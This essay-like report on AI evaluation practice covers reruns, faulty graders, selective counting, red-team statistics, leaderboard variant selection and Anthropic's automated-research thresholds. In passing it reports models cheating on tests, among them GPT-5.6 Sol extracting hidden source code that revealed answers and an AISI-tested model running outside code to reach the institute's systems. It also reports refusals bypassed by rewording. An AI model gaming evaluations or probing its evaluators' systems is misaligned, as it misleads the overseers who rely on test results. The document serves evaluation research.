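A strict critic would forbid all reruns after a bad result, on the grounds that they destroy evidence. The argument has four premises.

1. A pass is evidence only if the thing tested could have failed.
2. The people who order reruns know the first result, and they order reruns after failures but not after passes.
3. With enough attempts, something that deserves to fail will eventually pass.
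4. Decision-makers go by the last result.

If all four conditions hold, the organization was going to get a pass whatever the truth was. Its final pass is therefore worthless as evidence, and the earlier, informative failure is hidden.

The premise that it must be possible to fail a test is hard to dispute. Repeated attempts also produce lucky passes, but a reader who knows how many attempts there were can allow for that. The other two premises describe habits that an organization can change by deciding beforehand which events call for a rerun and by publishing both the original result and the rerun result.

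A rerun can provide information that the first run could not. A failure often has several possible causes, as the loss of the fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002 did, and a second run with one of them removed can help to tell them apart. METR runs each task six times when it tests an AI model. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR often has to restart runs because the equipment breaks or a task needs fixing. If reruns were banned, METR would have to report failures of its own equipment as failures of the model.

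A rerun cannot restore surprise. A staff that has lost a fleet to a sudden attack will be watching for the next one. Surprise can also be lost during a single test. At Y-12, witnesses said that word of the order of the remaining attacks spread among the guards after the first scenario. This is less of a problem in AI tests because a model normally starts each run with no memory of the last, although its developer does remember and can train the next version accordingly.

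### Five criteria

The critic is right about reruns that people order selectively and then report without the original results. Five criteria distinguish legitimate reruns from these, and they apply equally well to changes to rules and scoring.

1. The reason would hold whatever the result had been. One way to check is to see whether someone could have written the reason down before the test. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a large set of agent tests, contains a written rule of this kind. Its researchers rerun an attempt after a fault in the infrastructure or configuration. They do not rerun it because the agent ran out of time, refused the task or chose a poor approach.
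2. The first result stays on record. Readers can then see that there were two results and judge the reason for the second.
3. Someone without a stake in the result decides. People cannot prove what they would have done after a different result, and may not know themselves. At Y-12 the guard contractor helped to plan the tests that its own guards took, and the inspector general recommended reconsidering that arrangement.
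4. The change applies to both sides. In a war game this means red and blue. In an AI test it means every model on the list, and the passes as well as the failures. *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark, settles disputed questions this way. When one problem turned out to have two reasonable readings, its graders accepted either from any model that stated its choice and stuck to it.
5. The final claim is narrowed to match. If a change removed the possibility of some kind of failure, the organization can no longer claim to have tested for it.

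Keeping the first result matters most, because outsiders can't check the other four conditions without it. A disinterested decision-maker is the easiest condition to do without, if the reason for the rerun or rule change is clear and the records are open.

Restoring the ships in Millennium Challenge was fairly defensible. The live landing needed a fleet, and would have needed one even if a computer crash had removed the ships. General Kernan publicly admitted the sinking, although the controllers' tally counted only four ships destroyed. But he also made the decision to restore them, and he ran the command whose ideas were being tested. Treating both sides alike would have meant giving red back its missiles and boats and another chance at surprise, but a second surprise was no longer possible. The command could still have justified the decision by making no claim about the fleet's ability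 to survive a surprise attack.

The scripting is much harder to justify. The controllers took over red's decisions because blue had not cleared the way for the landing, a reason they would not have had if blue had been winning. They gave the orders only to red. The command admitted the scripting, but the admission did not become public for about a decade. Even the scripting would have been legitimate if the command had claimed less and called the exercise a rehearsal from July 29 on, which is close to what General Van Riper recommended.

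### A faulty grader

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. Its builders ran each task three times and set the grader to accept answers within a range estimated from those runs. When the three runs gave identical numbers, the grader rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. In December 2025 Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted an entry using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, pointed out several grading errors. The builders checked the model's answers by hand and accepted them on eight tasks. They removed a ninth task because it depended on data that had disappeared from the web. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose from 78% to 95%.

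There is an innocent explanation for the suspicious timing. The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, so hardly any of them got far enough to expose the errors. The reason for the correction is sound, the benchmark's builders made the decision rather than Carlini, and the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows both scores. However, the builders had checked only Opus 4.5's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran with the same software, still has its original 62% and may have lost points to the same errors. The builders can still claim that the benchmark is solved, since that requires only one model, but these scores don't support a claim about how far Opus 4.5 is ahead of the others.

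*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports corrections of this kind on a much larger scale. Physicists sorted apparent failures on six benchmarks into mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grader, and faults in the question or its official answer. In one case, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is equal to it. Across three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed only 4 of the 152 failures they examined to the model. On PRISM-Physics, one of the three, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 13% to almost 95%, while the number of questions fell from 100 to 74.

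Most of that correction is probably right, but on four of the six benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would not have found any wrong answers that a faulty grader had accepted. The method may also favor GPT-5.6-Sol over its rivals, because it removed bad questions that this model had missed and kept bad ones that only the others had missed.

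Graders can also give scores that are too high. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that altered the simulated world it was meant to check, which raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. The researchers corrected this by replaying the agents' recorded actions. Every agent's score fell by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and the ranking of the top agents changed. An audit of only the failed runs would have missed most of the error.

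### A broken tool

A model's failure is poor evidence about its ability if its tools did not work. This problem is common. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool improved performance by over 10%. A rerun easily meets the first criterion because the tool was broken regardless of the score. The fault is difficult to notice, however, because a broken tool, like weak elicitation, makes a dangerous model look safe. Developers who inspect the tools only after an alarming score will miss such faults and catch only those that exaggerate danger.

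The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set up a hacking test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The failed run couldn't measure hacking skill, but it revealed important behavior that a rerun might never have shown.

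Sometimes the rerun itself is faulty. Liu rescored old test runs from a telephone-support benchmark by having the software replay each recorded action. For four files, the software failed to recognize the type of test and left out the simulated customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed what looked like an ordinary result. A similar file that the software did recognize got its old score back, which showed that the failure to recognize the test type had caused the drop. Overwriting the old scores would have left nothing to compare with the new ones.

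Refusals are harder to classify. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that one model refused in about 30% of its attempts at a set of 71 hacking tasks, and AISI could not tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused. Harbor's rule counts refusals as genuine failures and forbids a rerun, which suits a test of propensity. A test of capability calls for AISI's caution, because a model may refuse a task it could solve.

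### A model that cheated

Models under test sometimes reach the right answer by forbidden means, such as finding the solution online or breaking into the grading software. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Every model it checked had tried to cheat. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does not limit the term to breaches of explicit instructions, and does not try to judge whether the model understood that a shortcut was unwelcome. An evaluator can therefore change a score by choosing a definition of cheating, before anyone decides what to do with the runs that meet it.

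METR (2026) had to decide how to score runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

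Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, so this option is less neutral than it sounds. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures is usually the best way to measure whether the model can do the task honestly, but extracting hidden code also takes skill, and a developer worried about cyberattacks would want to know that the model can do it. Counting them as failures also produces a lower score, which is convenient for a company hoping to stay below a danger threshold.

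METR did well on most of the five criteria. Its rule on cheating was already standard, it published all three estimates, and it said that none of them was a robust measure of the model's abilities. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR therefore claimed less from its own test but relied more on evidence from the company whose model it was evaluating.

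Checking for cheating is also one-sided, since reviewers who look for undeserved successes can only lower a score. METR has several people review suspicious runs before it changes their scores, and CAISI used human reviewers to confirm each successful case it reported from its old records. A fair procedure would put the same effort into finding undeserved failures, including those caused by broken tools.

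## What a result is worth when the test can be repeated

A pass is evidence of safety only if safe models pass more often than dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a safe model would produce the result, divided by the chance that a dangerous model would. A reader multiplies the odds that the model was safe before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because safe and dangerous models are equally likely to produce the result.

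### Three attempts at one test

Suppose that a safe model passes a certain test 90% of the time, a dangerous one passes 30% of the time, and one result does not affect the chances of the next. A safe model is then three times as likely to pass a single run as a dangerous one, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 3. After one pass, a reader who started at even odds has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance, that the model is safe.

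Now suppose the developer may try three times and announces a pass if any run succeeds. A safe model fails all three runs once in a thousand times (0.1³), so it almost always passes. A dangerous model fails all three 34.3% of the time (0.7³), so it passes 65.7% of the time. The ratio of the pass rates falls to about 1.5, and the chance that a model that passes is safe falls to about 60%. With ten attempts, a dangerous model would pass 97% of the time, so a pass would be almost no evidence of safety.

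This loss comes from counting the passes and leaving out the failures, not from repeating the test. If the developer runs the test three times, reports every run, and all three are passes, the ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and the chance that the model is safe is about 96%. Keeping the first result is an especially important criterion for a legitimate rerun because it stops the developer from leaving out an initial failure.

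The table adds the case of a model that fails twice and then passes.

| What the reader knows | Chance if safe | Chance if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, a pass | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| At least one pass in three runs | 99.9% | 65.7% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Two failures, then a pass | 0.9% | 14.7% | 0.06 | 6% |
| Three passes in three runs | 72.9% | 2.7% | 27 | 96% |

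A developer whose model failed twice and passed once could truthfully announce that the model had passed. Readers who assumed a single run would think the model was probably safe, but if they saw the full record, they would think it was very probably dangerous.

A developer can also count selectively in the cautious direction by treating any failure in three runs as an overall failure. A pass then has the full ratio of 27, but about 27% of safe models fail. This rule is often better for dangerous abilities because a real attacker can also keep trying.

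The ratio of 27 holds only if the runs are independent. Three runs that share a broken tool or a faulty grader tend to go wrong together. If the later runs always repeat the first result, three passes are no stronger evidence than one.

### When no attack succeeds

If a red team makes *n* attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. That value of *p* is the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence, so 300 failed attacks give a limit of about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

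The limit means that if the rate were above 1%, a clean record would have occurred less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. Even a 1% rate may not be reassuring, since attackers can make many attempts.

Selective counting weakens this result as well. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through a series of 300 attacks without a failure. If the developer can run three series and report the best, the chance that at least one has no failures rises to 14%, and with ten series it is about 40%.

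The 3/*n* rule assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that they are a fair sample of the attacks that worry the developer, and that the grader notices every success. Even ordinary test sets fit these assumptions poorly because many prompts are variations on a few templates. Kaur gives a standard correction. If prompts come in families of ten and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator should divide the number of prompts by 1.9. The 300 attempts then count as about 158, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

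Adaptive attackers break the assumptions. They learn from each refusal, so their chance of success changes as they go, and they look for the model's weakest point instead of sampling prompts at random. A model could refuse 999 out of 1,000 test prompts and still fail every time against one trick that an attacker can find and reuse.

Kaur counts an expert's hundred connected attempts as a single trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. We can therefore learn very little from one failed campaign about how often such campaigns succeed, because the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still 95%.

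One campaign can still be good evidence if, as in Kaur's earlier example, it breaks 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. A clean run is then as strong evidence as passing about 4,400 fixed prompts that a dangerous model fails once in a thousand tries. But if the same campaign also broke 85% of acceptable models, even five clean runs together would be slightly weaker evidence than that one. Evaluators therefore need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability, to measure how often their red team would find it. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report the red team's success rate.

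Another approach is to forecast rare failures from the prompts that come closest to causing them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's chance of producing the harmful behavior. They found that the highest chance grows predictably with the number of queries, and used this to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number they had tested. The method assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test, so it probably helps less against an attacker who invents a new kind of query.

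### Three conditions for a safety claim

Kaur's paper, from July 2026, sets three conditions that an evaluation must meet before anyone can infer from it how a model will behave in use:

1. Statistical sufficiency: the test is large enough to tell a real difference from chance.
2. Distributional validity: the test inputs represent what the model will meet after release.
3. Structural generalization: a good score reflects general robustness, and the model has not merely learned to refuse particular wordings.

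The paper compares a dangerous model with an acceptable one that produces harmful output half as often. Its main figures give the size of the test, which is the number of prompts that must all get harmless responses.

| What the clean result achieves | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is dangerous | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leaves a dangerous model under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
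| Cuts the odds that it is dangerous to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is adequate for harms that occur once in a hundred tries but far too small for those that occur once in ten thousand. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, about 59% of the time. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful response would not halve the odds of danger. Kaur thinks developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

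How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Someone who starts at even odds that a model is dangerous, and considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, should want the odds of danger cut to a hundredth. That takes 915 clean prompts if the harm rate is 1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur assumed these harm rates because good estimates for leading models are scarce. The comparison is also demanding. If the acceptable model were completely harmless, 69 clean prompts would halve the odds at the 1% rate, instead of 138. Even allowing for both points, a few hundred prompts are too few to test for rare, catastrophic harms.

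The evidence on the second condition is weaker. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use. As Kaur acknowledges, the test prompts could differ from ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers write, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

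Models fail the third condition when they refuse a request but comply when someone rewrites it in the past tense, in another language or in code. Repeated testing makes this failure more likely to go unnoticed. A developer that trains its model to refuse the prompts that got through, then runs the same list again, can get a perfect score without making the model much safer against new wordings.

Readers also need to know what the evaluator counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so that number is closer to the one that matters after release. Kaur wants developers to publish exact counts of this kind and to register their tests in advance.

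### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The operator uses the votes to score and rank the models. The ranking measures user preference, not safety, but it matters commercially, and there has been a well-documented dispute about selective counting.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the operator let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The NeurIPS conference version no longer names Meta in its abstract, but adds that the one model made public took second place.

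To measure the advantage, the researchers secretly submitted the same model twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, and they disclosed that the company had its own models on the leaderboard. Their simulation of the gain from private testing is less convincing, because in one passage they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants and in another about 50 points for 20.

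LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said the size of the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. LMArena put the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

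The operator was right about the simulation and that choosing the better of two models is a normal part of developing one. But overlapping margins of error do not refute the complaint, because a company that picks the highest of several scores benefits from chance differences. The margins on the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If 27 identical variants had independent scores with that much noise, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high. More votes reduce the noise, which explains the operator's lower figure. Votes cast after release also correct the score, but by then the company may already have advertised the inflated one.

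Separately, the leaderboard's operator said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added an entry for the publicly available version.

In its response, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. On September 18, 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" tag, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The tag applies to any model that users tested anonymously before its release, which is broader than LMArena had promised, and stays until enough new votes arrive. But the entry contains nothing about publishing the number of private variants or their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for both, along with a limit of perhaps three variants at a time.

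The operator, now called Arena, sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its annualized revenue from these sales reached $100 million by June 2026. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on problems such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. A company that privately tested many variants on a ranking like this could make its agents look safer than they are.

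Outsiders who don't know how many variants a company tested privately can only calculate how many it could have tested before a published lead might be due to luck. Yang and Chen (2026) do this under different assumptions in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them gives luck less opportunity than testing 27 unrelated models. In the scenarios they examined, 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries. They also found that 391 of 394 leads between neighboring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, were too small to be statistically meaningful even assuming no private testing. They recommend that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they tried and publish the answer in some form.

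Luck inflates the top score in a comparison, even when every result is public. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the 79.2% scored by the two tied leaders. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. For the same reason, a developer that compares several candidate models on a safety test and releases the best scorer will overestimate that model's safety. The developer can get a fair estimate by testing the chosen model again on new attacks and reporting that score, whatever it is.

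## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

Pass rates and likelihood ratios are useful only when people agree on what counts as a pass. Some of the most serious thresholds have no direct test. For example, nobody can grade whether a model could replace a researcher as they would grade an answer, so the developer has to judge. The developer can then change what it would take to accept that a model has crossed a threshold without changing the threshold's wording.

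### How a criterion moves

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic had to secure it to a certain standard and argue in writing that it had identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

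The choice of proxy can change the criterion. A proxy is what the developer measures because it cannot measure the ability directly. A set of programming problems, a survey of staff, and a month-long trial of the model in a junior researcher's job would all be reasonable proxies here, but the same model could cross the threshold on one and not on another.

Vague terms also make it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. "Fully" may or may not include deciding what to work on. A model may manage the job only after engineers improve its scaffolding (the harness and tools around it), and the wording doesn't specify how much improvement is allowed.

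Finally, the developer decides what to do with an answer that points to danger. Checking such an answer again is often right, but it becomes a problem when the developer accepts every reassuring answer without the same check.

### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

Anthropic had set cutoff scores on several automated tests. If a model scored below them, Anthropic could easily conclude that it lacked the ability and had not crossed the threshold, but a higher score would leave the question open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reported that the model had "roughly reached" those cutoffs.

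*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the results. In one test, the model had to speed up low-level computing code. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard setup. It averaged 21.24 on a set of 45 hard programming problems, just below the 50% mark. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too well for them to rule anything out. Anthropic described its position as a "gray zone" and expected that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

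This problem was foreseeable. When the previous model came out in November 2025, Hjalmar Wijk warned that all of its AI research tests were already close to saturation, as quoted in the forum post *wunan's shortform*. Three months later, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### The survey

Survey respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own field. Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely even after three months of work on elicitation and scaffolding. Three thought it likely with those improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

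Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It said that several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could do a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic said that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or took a more pessimistic view of the model on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

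Inconsistent answers are a good reason to ask someone again. But Anthropic could have checked the other eleven for inconsistencies too, such as calling replacement unlikely while reporting a very large boost to their own productivity. Estimates of that boost ranged from 30% to 700%.

One of the five never directly answered the question. This came out when METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that relied on the survey. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may be right, but the missing answer still can't be counted as a "no". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

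Anthropic did publish the original split of 11, 3 and 2 in the system card, so the first result stayed on record.

### Asking only one side again

To see how this kind of follow-up affects a count, suppose that anyone asked again has a 30% chance of changing their answer, whichever answer they gave first. The five answers that implied more risk are the "positives".

| Who answers again | Expected positives among the original five | Expected positives among the other eleven | Total |
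|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the five | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| All 16 | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 | 11 × 0.3 = 3.3 | 6.8 |

The same unreliable respondents produce a lower count in one procedure and a higher count in the other. Random changes in answers pull any count toward half the group, so this difference does not make 6.8 the better estimate. But following up only with the five can never raise the count, so a drop is weak evidence that the first answers were wrong.

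Random changes are also a poor explanation of what happened at Anthropic. If each of the five had a 30% chance of changing their answer, the chance of at least four changing would be only about 3%. The question may have confused them, as Anthropic thought, or they may have realized which answer would be easier for their employer. If the question was confusing, some of the eleven may have misread it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one.

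It is also possible that the eleven were quite sure of their answers. If 80% of the five and 5% of the eleven would change their minds, asking all 16 leaves about 1.6 positives, compared with 1 from asking only the five. In that case the one-sided follow-up did little harm. Messaging the eleven as well would have helped Anthropic find out whether this was so.

### METR's review of the February report

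METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the follow-up as a minor issue. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five strongly, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Mowshowitz was more suspicious, wondering whether the company had in effect reminded people how important it was not to say yes.

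METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was close to zero would have chosen the same answer. If all 16 had believed 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. Mowshowitz similarly argued that even a 10% chance is too high to rule out a threshold. The dispute over the follow-up is therefore less important, because even 16 sincere answers of "under 50%" would not show that the risk was very low.

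The survey's framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title included the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and staff read in the first line that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the framing and the small sample minor issues as well.

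METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, based on its own randomized trial of how AI affected software developers' productivity. According to wunan, people in that trial tended to overestimate how much AI helped them. That bias would make the survey overstate the model's ability, so not all of the survey's errors favor Anthropic.

Two of METR's objections were about the threshold's role in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to automate AI research was also unable to automate other dangerous research, such as work on weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI progress without replacing researchers entirely. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the research direction, the threshold would not have been crossed, but the danger it was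 meant to detect could already exist.

Even small changes in wording can affect a claim like this. The survey asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements, but the risk report omitted "modest", so Anthropic seemed to be reporting that staff had ruled out replacement even after larger improvements. METR expected Anthropic to restore the word and correct the account of the missing answer, so it removed both points from an updated version of its review. It still advised readers to start with the original review.

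METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any of the relevant fields. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other useful evidence. But much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

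### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

By August 2026 Anthropic had adopted a different threshold for automated research, which its *Risk Report* (2026) explains. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR breaks the threshold into two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

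According to the public report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes from METR's account. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

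The public and private statements do not contradict each other, because people can believe that a number is probably below two and still think it could plausibly be above. But the public statement gave Anthropic's best guess and left out the doubt, which mattered more to anyone who wanted to know how close the decision was. A gap of 0.03 is far too small to support a firm "not yet" when the measurement is this uncertain.

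In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's own measurement

The review was part of a larger project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews with its staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

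The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

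The threshold of two is therefore inside nearly every range METR reported, and an analyst could honestly put the company on either side of it. A post about an earlier model, *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, describes the same difficulty. The same data showed a speedup of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the date the analyst used to separate older models from newer ones.

The conclusion can also depend on which models are considered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration. That argument is much harder to make when the unreleased models are included.

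METR's evidence on what caused the acceleration is weaker. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust. METR thought a lot of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

The 80% figure also shows that the threshold is ambiguous about how much of the speedup must come from AI. Suppose progress is exactly twice as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold if AI must double the pace by itself, but it would have if the doubling only needs to be mostly due to AI. Cotra's summary favors the second reading, and Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already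 crossed the line. This was a personal view, and Cotra had neither worked on METR's assessment nor seen the redacted parts. At about the same time, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Twice as fast at what?

"Twice as fast" can refer to several quantities that differ widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The median estimate in the Opus 4.6 survey had been a 100% boost, which is already a doubling.

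Even a claim about productivity can have several meanings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a strict one, that the company would do equally well without any AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

Cotra explains how a huge boost to researchers can produce a much smaller boost to progress. A model's overall capability grows with training compute and with better algorithms, which multiply each other's effect, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total:

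½ + (½ × 3) = 2.

If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

Better algorithms in turn require both research labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and only labor increases, it has to grow by the square of the desired speedup in algorithmic progress. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas and good ones get harder to find.

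In the same model, with equal contributions from compute and algorithms, doubling research labor speeds up overall progress only about 1.2 times. A developer that chose labor as its proxy would have reached a factor of two long before one that chose capabilities. Anthropic's threshold is about capabilities, so the company did not have to count its employees' reports of doubled productivity as a crossing. But most readers of its public statement would not have known this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) presented the statement as a claim about how fast the company's research was moving.

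### The saturation defense

Anthropic could reply that once its measurements saturate, it has to use judgment, and this is largely true. A benchmark made of short tasks was never a complete measure of a researcher's job, and METR also had to use judgment to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also found that it was becoming more difficult to measure what models can do in AI research.

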